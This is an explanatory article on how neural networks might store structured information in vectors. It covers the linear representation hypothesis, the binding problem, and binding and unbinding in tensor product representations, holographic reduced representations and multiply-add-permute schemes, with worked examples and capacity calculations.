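# Reading and decomposing vector representations in neural networks by unbinding

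## What does it mean to store structure in a vector?

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A language model turns the sentence *cats chase dogs* into vectors. These have to encode how the words are arranged as well as the words themselves, because *dogs chase cats* means something else. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, try to recover both. One way to do this is unbinding, an algebraic operation that takes a vector combining several items, together with a position such as "subject", and returns the item in that position. It works only if the vector combines its items in a suitable way, so its usefulness depends on how trained networks store information.

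### Activation vectors

An activation vector, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one input position. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), give each token a starting vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. For the input *Dogs jump.* a typical layer produces three vectors, one each for *Dogs*, *jump* and the period, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In the seven language models they studied, each vector contained between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

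Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each token the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Attention lets the vector at a late token hold information about everything before it. This is why McCoy and colleagues looked for whole sentences in the vector at the closing period, the first point at which a left-to-right model has processed every word.

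The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, meaning patterns across many numbers. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many numbers and each number takes part in many concepts. The alternative is a local code, in which each concept has its own neuron (a single unit of the network, with one number as its activity).

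Several recent results have revived interest in single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activation vectors into parts. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most neurons are understandable as they stand, and a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes them as sparse and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

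All of this concerns neurons inside the MLPs. The residual stream is still distributed, because each active neuron adds a whole vector to it and many neurons are active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons must be kept on each token to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total; the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had one clear function, the activation vector would still be a sum of many contributions, and reading it would require separating them.

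### The linear representation hypothesis

The most common account of what goes into the sum is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalise it as follows. The network encodes an input as a set of concepts c₁ to cₙ, each concept has its own fixed vector e(c), and the activation vector h is their sum:

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

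*How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives an example in which the vector for *Paris* might be the sum of the vectors for "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball". In a common variant, each concept vector has a weight for how strongly the concept applies, and most weights are zero. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the standard way to read a weight back, which is to take the inner product of the activation vector with the concept's vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

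This readout is exact when the concept vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two of them is zero. A space of d dimensions can hold only d such vectors, and researchers generally assume that language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The vectors can then be at best nearly orthogonal, so each readout includes a little of every other stored item. This noise is called crosstalk. Storing several items in one vector by adding their vectors is called superposition, although many authors use that word only when there are more concepts than dimensions.

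A feature can be read out with a different vector from the one that stores it, so two features can be read out cleanly even if their stored vectors overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses "cat" and "happy" as examples to distinguish how a network stores a feature from how a later computation accesses it. Suppose "cat" is stored as [1, 0] and "happy" as [0.6, 0.8]. Their inner product is 0.6, so reading "cat" with its own vector would give a false signal whenever "happy" was present. The vector [1, −0.75] has an inner product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so it reads out only "cat". Similarly, [0, 1.25] reads out only "happy".

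The evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis for many features but not as a general law. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding features that are not directions doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues propose stating the model, location in the network, feature and dataset for every claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

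### The binding problem

A plain sum of word vectors loses the order of the words. McCoy and colleagues illustrate addition with *dogs jump*: if *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], the sentence is [2.6, 1.5]. Now let *cats* be [1.0, 0.5] and *chase* be [0.4, 1.1]:

- *cats chase dogs*: [1.0, 0.5] + [0.4, 1.1] + [2.0, −0.3] = [3.4, 1.3]
- *dogs chase cats*: [2.0, −0.3] + [0.4, 1.1] + [1.0, 0.5] = [3.4, 1.3]

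Longer vectors would not help, because addition gives the same result in any order. A later layer could not tell the two sentences apart from this vector alone, because both sentences produce the same vector. Adding the vectors for the parts also gives the same result for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or for a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck.

Trained networks evidently do better than this. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which compress a whole sequence into one vector, to copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and every network reached perfect accuracy. A vector that recorded only which numbers were present would be the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, so a network could not copy or reverse both correctly. The networks must therefore store order too, though how they do so is an open question.

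This is a case of the binding problem, a term from neuroscience for the puzzle of how the brain joins separate pieces of information, such as the colour and shape of one object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the example of a network with features for colours and fruits. If "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" are all active, these activations don't determine which fruit has which colour. They considered the problem a limitation of existing networks and attributed the networks' poor generalisation to it.

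In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged neural networks as models of the mind, focusing on how they represent structure. They argued that such networks are inherently limited in expressing directed relations and could match a symbol-manipulating system only by implementing one. Many of the replies proposed ways to bind items together inside vectors, including Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation of 1990.

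### Fillers and roles

Most of these proposals describe a structure as a set of fillers and roles. A filler is a content item, and a role is the position it occupies. In *cats chase dogs*, the fillers are *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, and their roles are subject, verb and object. The choice of roles is a hypothesis about the network. In the list Q M Z C, the letter M could have the role "second", "third from the end" or "between Q and Z", and a network might use any of these.

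The simplest way to include roles is to give each role-filler pair its own vector. The sentence *cats chase dogs* then becomes e(cats-as-subject) + e(chase-as-verb) + e(dogs-as-object), which differs from the sum for *dogs chase cats*. This solves the order problem without changing the linear representation hypothesis, because each pair is just another concept.

Treating each filler-role pair as a separate concept requires more vectors. Zhang and McCoy used test sentences with 5 verbs and 77 occupations that could be either subject or object. Representing each pair separately would take 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 vectors, compared with 85 for the 82 fillers and 3 roles. The difference is modest here, but the number of possible pairs grows as the product of the number of words and the number of roles. A vocabulary of 50,000 words in 20 grammatical roles would need a million pair vectors, compared with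 50,020 vectors for words and roles separately. Sentences inside sentences add more roles.

McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that language models store pairs this way, partly because of the number of vectors required. That number doesn't rule it out, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions, and a network might learn vectors only for the pairs that matter in training. A stronger objection is that if the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated, nothing about one carries over to the other, and no rule predicts the vector for a pair from the vectors for other pairs. The two accounts therefore imply different results for new combinations, which an experiment can test.

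Binding instead combines a filler vector and a role vector by a fixed rule, usually some kind of multiplication, into one vector or matrix that represents the pair. Adding the bound pairs together (bundling) then gives a vector for the whole structure. *Cats* has the same filler vector in both sentences, but binding it to the subject role gives a different result from binding it to the object role, so the sums differ. Unbinding reverses the rule for one chosen role.

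### Presence, form and use

The statement that a network "represents" who is chasing whom can mean that the information is present in the vector, that it has a particular form there, or that the network uses it, and each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

The presence of information is the easiest property to show, but we often learn little from it. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives an example from neuroscience. A classifier trained to distinguish the brain's responses to one photograph of a cat and one photograph of a dog should succeed even on signals from the retina, because any two different photographs produce different patterns there. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs in a simple form, the experimenter has to test the classifier on new cats and dogs.

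The form in which a network stores information affects how well simple models can read it. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers trained linear probes on a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Probes trained to label discs as black or white were 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to label them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so the difference came from how the network had arranged the information.

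Neither result shows that the network relies on what the probe finds. To test that, researchers usually make a causal intervention, in which they edit the activation vector and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, when researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. What a probe finds can differ from what the network uses. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports in which the best vector for predicting a network's behaviour was not the best one for steering it. They speculate that a layer may add a transformed copy of the previous token's content to the current token. A concept such as toxicity would then appear along two directions. A probe could detect either, while later layers might depend mostly on one.

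A related distinction is between decoding and encoding. Decoding reads one property out of the vector, such as the subject of the sentence. Encoding starts with a hypothesis about the vector's contents, computes the vector that the hypothesis implies, and compares it with the real one. Both terms come from neuroscience, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to artificial networks, where decoders are usually called probes. A decoder for the subject can be perfectly accurate and still leave nearly all of the vector unexplained. Kriegeskorte and Douglas think an encoding model constrains theories more strongly because it has to account for the whole vector.

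They add that one successful model, of either kind, is weak evidence until it has outperformed others. For word order, an obvious alternative is a model that gives every word the same role. If a model with distinct roles rebuilds the vectors much better, the roles are probably capturing something real. Even then, a good fit shows only that the model captures what is in the vector, and the model may also contain distinctions that the network does not make. McCoy and colleagues note that a model whose roles count positions from both ends of a list could perfectly match a network that counts only from the left, because the richer set of roles contains the simpler one.

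Unbinding reads out one item at a time, as a decoder does, but it depends on a hypothesis about how the vector encodes structure. The researcher must choose the roles and the binding rule before computing anything. If that hypothesis is wrong, the calculation still returns a vector, but the vector may mean nothing.

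## How does unbinding recover one part of a combined vector?

Binding multiplies a filler by a role, and unbinding multiplies again to cancel the role. The second multiplication also acts on every other filler-role pair in the combined vector. Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) can remove the other pairs completely, but its representations grow with every level of structure. Later schemes keep every vector the same length but leave noise in the result, so their users match the result against a list of known items.

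### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, bound a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of the filler vector f by every entry of the role vector r. The products form a matrix with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. This matrix is the outer product, or tensor product, of the two vectors, written f ⊗ r or f rᵀ. Adding the matrices for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure:

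S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

If each role vector has a single 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, each filler ends up in its own column. Smolensky pointed out that many earlier networks worked this way. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions. With other role vectors, the fillers overlap in the same columns, so a reader cannot find a filler by looking at a single column.

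To read out the filler of role j, Smolensky used an unbinding vector uⱼ, chosen so that its inner product with rⱼ is 1 and its inner product with every other role vector is 0:

rᵢ · uⱼ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the matrix S by uⱼ turns each pair into its filler times a single number, rᵢ · uⱼ:

S uⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + f₂(r₂ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

The sum multiplies every filler by 0 except fⱼ, which it multiplies by 1. The result is exactly fⱼ, no matter how many other pairs S contains or how similar the fillers are.

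Unbinding vectors exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if r₃ = r₁ + r₂, any vector that has an inner product of 0 with both r₁ and r₂ also has an inner product of 0 with r₃, so no vector can read out role 3 alone. A space of d dimensions holds at most d linearly independent vectors, which limits exact unbinding to d roles at a time.

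If the role vectors are the rows of a square matrix, the unbinding vectors are the columns of its inverse. With fewer roles than dimensions, the pseudoinverse is used instead. Each unbinding vector depends on all the roles, so adding a role that overlaps with r₁ changes u₁ even though r₁ stays the same.

Smolensky's theorem also assumes that each role has only one filler. If two fillers share a role, unbinding returns their sum. The same procedure can recover a role from its filler, as long as the filler vectors are linearly independent. It is more common for two roles to share a filler. In *dogs chase dogs*, for example, unbinding with *dogs* would return the subject role plus the object role. Smolensky noted that unbinding with a filler makes it possible to check in one operation whether that filler occurs anywhere in a tree.

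### A worked example with two roles

Let the subject role be r₁ = [1, 0] and the object role be r₂ = [0.6, 0.8], the same vectors that stored "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example. The unbinding vectors are u₁ = [1, −0.75] and u₂ = [0, 1.25], which read out those two features without interference. The fillers are again *cats* = [1.0, 0.5] and *dogs* = [2.0, −0.3]. This example omits the verb because three roles cannot be linearly independent in two dimensions.

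With *cats* as subject and *dogs* as object, the matrices are:

- *cats* ⊗ subject: top row [1.0, 0], bottom row [0.5, 0]
- *dogs* ⊗ object: top row [1.2, 1.6], bottom row [−0.18, −0.24]
- their sum S: top row [2.2, 1.6], bottom row [0.32, −0.24]

Taking the inner product of each row of S with an unbinding vector recovers both fillers:

- S u₁ = [2.2 − 1.2, 0.32 + 0.18] = [1.0, 0.5], which is *cats*
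- S u₂ = [1.6 × 1.25, −0.24 × 1.25] = [2.0, −0.3], which is *dogs*

Swapping the two animals gives a different matrix, with rows [2.6, 0.8] and [0, 0.4]. The same u₁ now returns *dogs*, and u₂ returns *cats*.

Smolensky also described a simpler procedure, self-addressing unbinding, which uses the role vector itself instead of an unbinding vector. Here it gives:

S r₁ = [2.2, 0.32] = *cats* + 0.6 × *dogs*

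The weight of 0.6 is the inner product of the two roles. In general, unbinding role i this way mixes in the filler of role j with a weight of (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ) relative to the correct filler. If the roles are orthogonal, this weight is zero and self-addressing unbinding gives the right filler, apart from its length. In this example, *dogs* is a longer vector than *cats*, so even at a weight of 0.6 it makes the result, [2.2, 0.32], closer to *dogs* than to *cats*. Someone who looked for the nearest known word would wrongly conclude that the subject was *dogs*.

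Self-addressing unbinding has the advantage of working for any set of roles, including sets too large to be linearly independent. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Haley and Smolensky that unbinding can be highly accurate without linear independence. Its accuracy depends on the number of stored pairs and how much the roles overlap.

### Holographic reduced representations

The outer product of two vectors with 1,000 numbers each has a million numbers. Using that product as a filler in a larger structure means binding it to another vector, which gives a billion numbers if that vector also has 1,000. Plate (1995) reports in *Holographic Reduced Representations* that Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, such as four levels. Wattenberg and Viégas call the outer product "a cheat" as a way of combining two vectors because the result isn't in the original vectors' space.

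Plate instead compressed the outer product back to the original length using circular convolution, an operation from signal processing. For two vectors c and x with three entries each, the result t = c ⊛ x is:

- t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The nine products on the right are the nine entries of the outer product, each used once. Circular convolution adds them along diagonals that wrap around the edge of the matrix.

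To unbind, Plate convolved t with an approximate inverse of c, written c*. It has the same entries as c in a different order: c₀ stays first and the rest run backwards, so for three entries c* = [c₀, c₂, c₁]. The first entry of c* ⊛ t works out as:

x₀(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)(c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₂c₀)

Plate drew the entries of each vector at random, with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the vector's length. The squares then add up to about 1, while the mixed products can be positive or negative and average zero. The expression is therefore x₀ plus noise, and the other entries follow the same pattern. Even with only one pair stored, the noise has about the same variance as the entries of x, though in a long vector it is unlikely to resemble any other particular item.

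An exact inverse usually exists too, but Plate found it less useful when a vector holds several pairs. The Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a set of frequencies, each with a magnitude and an angle, and convolution multiplies the magnitudes and adds the angles. Both inverses flip the sign of each angle. The exact inverse also divides by the magnitudes, so a magnitude of 0.1 means that everything at that frequency is multiplied by 10, including the other pairs' contributions. For vectors whose magnitudes are all 1, which Plate called unitary, the two inverses are identical, and unbinding a single pair is exact. Even then, the other pairs remain as noise, because the inverse of a role depends only on that role, whereas an unbinding vector in a TPR is computed from all the roles.

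Because of the noise, a holographic reduced representation (HRR) needs a clean-up step. The system stores all the item vectors in a codebook, compares the noisy result with each one, and returns the closest. If none is close enough, it should report that it found no match. Plate stored the vectors in an array and computed the inner product of each with the noisy result.

Plate tested this on vectors of 512 numbers. The sentence *Mark ate the fish* was the sum of a label for the verb and two bound pairs, rescaled to have an expected length of 1:

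eat + (eat-agent ⊛ Mark) + (eat-object ⊛ the fish)

Unbinding the agent gave a vector whose inner product was 0.62 with *Mark*, 0.47 with *John* and 0.41 with *Paul*. Clean-up still returned *Mark*, but *John* and *Paul* scored this high because Plate had built each person's vector by adding shared vectors for "being" and "person" to a random one for the individual. When Plate unbound the object from *John ate*, which has none, the best match was *food* at 0.07, which is low enough to treat as no answer.

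*Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars (2020)* also distinguishes HRRs and similar compressed schemes, which lose information and need clean-up, from TPRs built from basis vectors, which don't. HRRs are still in use. For example, *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes a version of the programming language Lisp built on them.

### Multiply-add-permute

Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, introduced a simpler binding operation, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Gayler's later *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* calls the scheme multiply-add-permute (MAP). In MAP, bundling adds vectors, and permutation reorders a vector's entries to protect it from the other two operations. The same paper named the wider family, which includes HRRs, "vector symbolic architectures"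 (VSAs).

A vector whose entries are all +1 or −1 is its own inverse, because (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) both equal 1. Binding a filler to a role and then multiplying by the role again returns the filler exactly, so the noise comes only from the other pairs in the sum.

An example with eight entries can be worked by hand. The codebook contains *cats*, *dogs* and *chase*, and the structure again has *cats* as subject and *dogs* as object.

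| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| subject | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 |
| object | +1 −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 |
| *cats* | +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 +1 |
| *dogs* | −1 +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 +1 |
| *chase* | −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 |
| subject × *cats* | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 −1 |
| object × *dogs* | −1 −1 −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 |
| sum of the two pairs | 0 −2 0 +2 0 0 −2 −2 |
| subject × sum | 0 −2 0 +2 0 0 −2 +2 |

The last row is the result of unbinding the subject. It equals *cats* plus a noise term, subject × object × *dogs*, and half of its entries have cancelled to zero. Its inner products with the codebook are:

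- *cats*: 8
- *chase*: 4
- *dogs*: 0

Clean-up returns *cats*. *Chase* scores 4, although the structure doesn't contain it, because the noise term resembles it by chance. Such chance resemblances are common in vectors this short. Unbinding the object works the same way. Multiplying the sum by the object vector gives 0 +2 0 +2 0 0 +2 +2, which scores 8 with *dogs*, 4 with *chase* and 0 with *cats*.

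Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, describes an equivalent scheme for vectors of 0s and 1s. Binding there is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Replacing 0 with +1 and 1 with −1 turns XOR into ordinary multiplication. In Kanerva's example, a record for a person binds the role "name" (X) to *Mary Myrtle* (A), "sex" (Y) to *female* (B) and "year of birth" (Z) to *1966* (C). Unbinding the name then gives:

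X × (X × A + Y × B + Z × C) = A + (X × Y × B) + (X × Z × C)

Clean-up finds A because the two terms in brackets resemble nothing in the codebook. Kanerva used vectors of 10,000 bits. At that length, two random vectors almost always differ in close to half their bits, so accidental matches like the one with *chase* are very unlikely.

### Order and nesting

Sequences need roles for positions, and a scheme can either choose a separate random vector for each position or generate all of them from one. Plate's way of generating them was repeated binding. A single vector p marks the first position, p ⊛ p the second, and p ⊛ p ⊛ p the third, so that the list Q M Z becomes:

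(p ⊛ Q) + (p ⊛ p ⊛ M) + (p ⊛ p ⊛ p ⊛ Z)

Unbinding twice with p* brings out M. Plate warned that the length of the repeated products can grow exponentially, which a unitary p prevents.

This doesn't work for +1/−1 vectors under the elementwise product. There p × p is a vector of 1s, so p × p × p is just p, and the first and third positions would have the same role. Permutation solves this. Let Π stand for a fixed reordering of a vector's entries, such as moving each one place to the right. Following the pattern Kanerva uses, Q M Z becomes:

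ΠΠQ + ΠM + Z

Reversing the permutation once in the sum ΠΠQ + ΠM + Z gives ΠQ + M + Π⁻¹Z. When the vectors are long and random, the reordered Q and Z look like noise, and clean-up returns M. Kanerva mostly used such sums to predict the next item in a sequence. If a memory contains the sum for Q M Z, probing it with ΠΠQ + ΠM retrieves the whole sum, because the two vectors are similar, and subtracting the probe leaves Z.

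Permutation can also preserve the order of the two vectors in a bound pair. Circular convolution and the elementwise product give the same result in either order, so the pair doesn't record which vector was the role and which the filler. In nested structures, "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" would then have the same combined role. Plate reduced this problem by giving each verb its own roles, and noted that permuting the two vectors differently before binding removes it. Kanerva permutes only one vector, so the bound pair is ΠA × B. Multiplying it by B and then reversing the permutation returns A.

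Nesting requires no new operation when vectors have a fixed length, because a sentence's vector is the same size as a word's and can itself be a filler. Plate encoded *Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish* by binding the vector for *Mark ate the fish* to the object role of *cause*. There are two ways to find out who ate. The slower way is to unbind the object of *cause*, clean up the result, and unbind the eater from the clean sentence. In Plate's test, the inner sentence scored highest in the first step, with 0.63, and *Mark* then scored 0.62. This method works only if the codebook already contains the inner sentence. The faster way is to unbind both roles at once, without the intermediate clean-up. *Mark* still scored highest, but with 0.27 against 0.23 for *Paul*.

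A TPR represents nested structure by adding another tensor product, f ⊗ r ⊗ q, where q is the role of the inner structure in the outer one. A reader unbinds q and then r, and both steps are exact if the roles at each level are linearly independent. Smolensky showed that basic operations on trees, such as taking the left or right branch or joining two trees, are linear in this representation, so a network could carry them out with a single layer of weights. The drawback is that each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation by the dimension of that level's role vectors.

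The binding problem can return one level up. Gayler's example is a scene with a little star and a red star. If binding joins each star to its property, the scene is:

(little × star) + (red × star) = (little + red) × star

The right-hand side equally describes one star that is both little and red. Giving the properties roles, such as "size" and "colour", doesn't help on its own, because adding the two descriptions still mixes their properties. Each object needs its own label, bound to everything in its description. Gayler computed this label by permuting the description, which avoids having to invent a new vector for every object.

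### VSAs as special cases of TPRs

The fixed-length schemes all start from the same products as a TPR. Circular convolution adds up diagonals of the outer product, and the elementwise product keeps only the entries on its main diagonal and discards the others. Both steps are linear. If someone writes out the nine entries of a 3 × 3 outer product as a list, each step amounts to multiplying that list by a fixed matrix W with three rows, filled with 0s and 1s. Since adding pairs before or after multiplying by W gives the same result, the vector for a whole structure is:

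W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ)

This is a linearly transformed TPR, the form that McCoy and colleagues fit to trained networks, with their constant offset b set to zero. The argument applies beyond these two schemes. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* defines a VSA as having a bilinear product, so the bound pair is linear in either the filler or the role when the other is fixed. Any bilinear product of two vectors equals some fixed matrix applied to their outer product.

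The match is exact only if bundling is plain addition. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) lists eleven schemes, several of which bundle differently. Kanerva's bit vectors and one version of MAP apply a threshold to the sum to make its entries two-valued again. Three schemes for sparse bit vectors combine items with a logical OR. A linearly transformed TPR can describe the sum but not the threshold applied to it.

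Seen this way, the schemes differ in what a given role does to its filler:

| Binding rule | Effect of a fixed role on the filler |
|---|---|
| Circular convolution | Multiplies it by a matrix in which each row is the row above, shifted by one place |
| Elementwise product | Multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the role |
| Permutation | Reorders the entries |
| Outer product | Makes one copy of the filler for each entry of the role, scaled by that entry |

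A linearly transformed TPR can reproduce any of these binding rules, because W can take whatever values fit best. If such a model fits a network's activation vectors well, that supports the claim that each filler contributes through a linear operation set by its role and that these contributions are summed. It doesn't show which binding rule the network uses. Some of the rules differ only by a change of coordinates. For example, a Fourier transform turns circular convolution into an elementwise product of complex numbers. To tell the rules apart, a researcher would have to fit a separate model restricted to each rule and compare the fits.

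Unbinding from a linearly transformed TPR takes two additional steps, subtracting b and then undoing W. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the effect of W and b with letters coded as A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so that the pair CA is [3, 1]. Suppose that W has rows [1, 2] and [−1, 1] and that b = [0.5, 0]. The pair CA becomes [5.5, −2], whose entries are no longer letter codes. Subtracting b gives [5, −2], and multiplying by the inverse of W returns [3, 1].

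Whether W can be undone depends on how much it compresses. Two fillers with 512 free entries each make 1,024 unknowns, and an HRR stores them in 512 numbers, so infinitely many pairs of fillers would produce the same vector. Clean-up can still find the right ones because the candidates are limited to the items in the codebook. A network's activation vectors may not need this compression. If its fillers vary along only 200 dimensions, ten linearly independent roles need 2,000 numbers, which a 4,000-dimensional vector can hold without loss.

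## How much can one vector hold before noise and interference defeat the readout?

A fixed-length vector has no definite limit on how many pairs it can hold. Each extra pair adds crosstalk to every readout, and clean-up returns the right item until a wrong item in the codebook scores higher. The number of pairs that fit depends on the length of the vectors, the size of the codebook and the error rate the user will accept. For random vectors, this number can be calculated with basic statistics.

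### Crosstalk between random vectors

Suppose a MAP system stores k filler-role pairs as the sum of the products rᵢ × fᵢ. Each role and filler vector has D entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the codebook contains M items. Multiplying the sum by the first role, r₁, gives the first filler, f₁, plus k − 1 noise terms of the form r₁ × rᵢ × fᵢ. Each noise term is a random vector of +1s and −1s.

Clean-up takes the inner product of this result with every item in the codebook. Dividing by D puts the scores on a convenient scale:

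- The right item scores 1, plus noise from k − 1 terms with a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/D).
- A wrong item scores 0, plus noise from all k terms with a standard deviation of √(k/D).

The right item's score therefore exceeds any given wrong item's score by 1 on average. The noise terms in the two scores are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √((2k − 1)/D).

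The table gives results for D = 4,096 and M = 2,996. The fourth column is the sum, over the 2,995 wrong items, of the chance that each scores higher than the correct one. This sum is an upper limit on the chance of an error.

| Pairs | Standard deviation of the lead | Average lead, in standard deviations | Upper limit on error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | 37 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
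| 50 | 0.156 | 6.4 | under 1 in a million | under 1 in a million |
| 100 | 0.220 | 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.312 | 3.2 | none | 18% |

At 200 pairs the chances add up to about 2, which guarantees nothing. Even so, the readout is still right about 82% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a random guess. The last column uses a formula from Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, for the probability that the right item beats all the others at once:

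P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(M−1) dh, where s = √(D/k)

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The formula gives the probability that all M − 1 wrong items score lower than the correct one, averaged over the correct item's possible scores.

These error rates are for a single readout. Someone who unbinds all 100 pairs, with a 0.4% error rate for each, has roughly a three in ten chance of making at least one mistake.

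When errors are rare, the formula of Frady and colleagues reduces to a simple rule for the length needed at an error rate of ε:

D ≈ 4k ln(M / 2ε)

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the required vector length. Codebook size matters much less, because the length depends only on its logarithm. At a 1% error rate, increasing the codebook from 3,000 items to 9 million increases the length by about two thirds. The rule slightly overestimates the length needed, giving about 4,800 entries for 100 pairs when 4,096 are enough.

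The same value of s applies to HRRs, MAP and binding with random orthogonal matrices. In simulations of all three, the measured accuracy matched the formula.

### Flipped entries and rounding

Suppose a random fraction p of the combined vector's entries change sign. A fraction 1 − p of the entries still count towards the right item and a fraction p count against it, so its average score falls from 1 to 1 − 2p. The crosstalk stays about the same size, because reversing a random sign leaves it random.

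With two pairs stored, flipping a quarter of the vector's entries halves the right item's score but leaves it about 16 standard deviations ahead. With 100 pairs, flipping a tenth raises the error rate from 0.4% to about 7%. Making up for flipping a fraction p of the entries takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many entries, which is 1.6 times for a tenth and four times for a quarter.

Schemes that keep only the sign of each entry after bundling also lose information. Each sign agrees with a given pair with a probability of about 1/2 + 1/√(2πk) for large k. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved that the length needed still grows as k log M. The constant is larger because taking signs multiplies s by √(2/π), or about 0.8, the same loss as flipping a tenth of the entries. The vectors must therefore be about 1.57 times as long.

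Rounding after every addition is far more damaging than rounding once at the end. Clarkson and colleagues considered a system that adds one vector at a time and rounds each entry to its sign after each addition. After r vectors, an entry matches the first vector's with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ. After ten vectors, the first one's score is 0.002, well below the noise level of 0.016 for 4,096 entries. Rounding once, after adding all ten, would leave it at about 0.25.

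A milder form of rounding limits each entry to a fixed range. Frady and colleagues found that if a recurrent network does this at every step, old items fade gradually, so the network can process an endless stream of new items without its memory overflowing.

### Measurements of eleven schemes

Schlegel and colleagues measured capacity directly. They drew roles and fillers from a codebook of 1,000 random vectors, bundled the bound pairs, and tried to recover every role and filler by unbinding. For 15 pairs, these were the shortest vectors that gave 99% accuracy in some of the schemes:

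| Scheme | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| HRR with complex numbers of magnitude 1 | 340 |
| Sparse bits, shifted in segments | 410 |
| MAP with plain sums | 490 |
| HRR | 520 |
| Sparse bits, shifted as a whole | 570 |
| Kanerva's bit vectors | 750 |
| MAP with signs only | 780 |

The theory agrees closely with these measurements. The formula for P(correct) gives about 490 entries for plain sums, and multiplying by 1.57 gives about 770 for signs.

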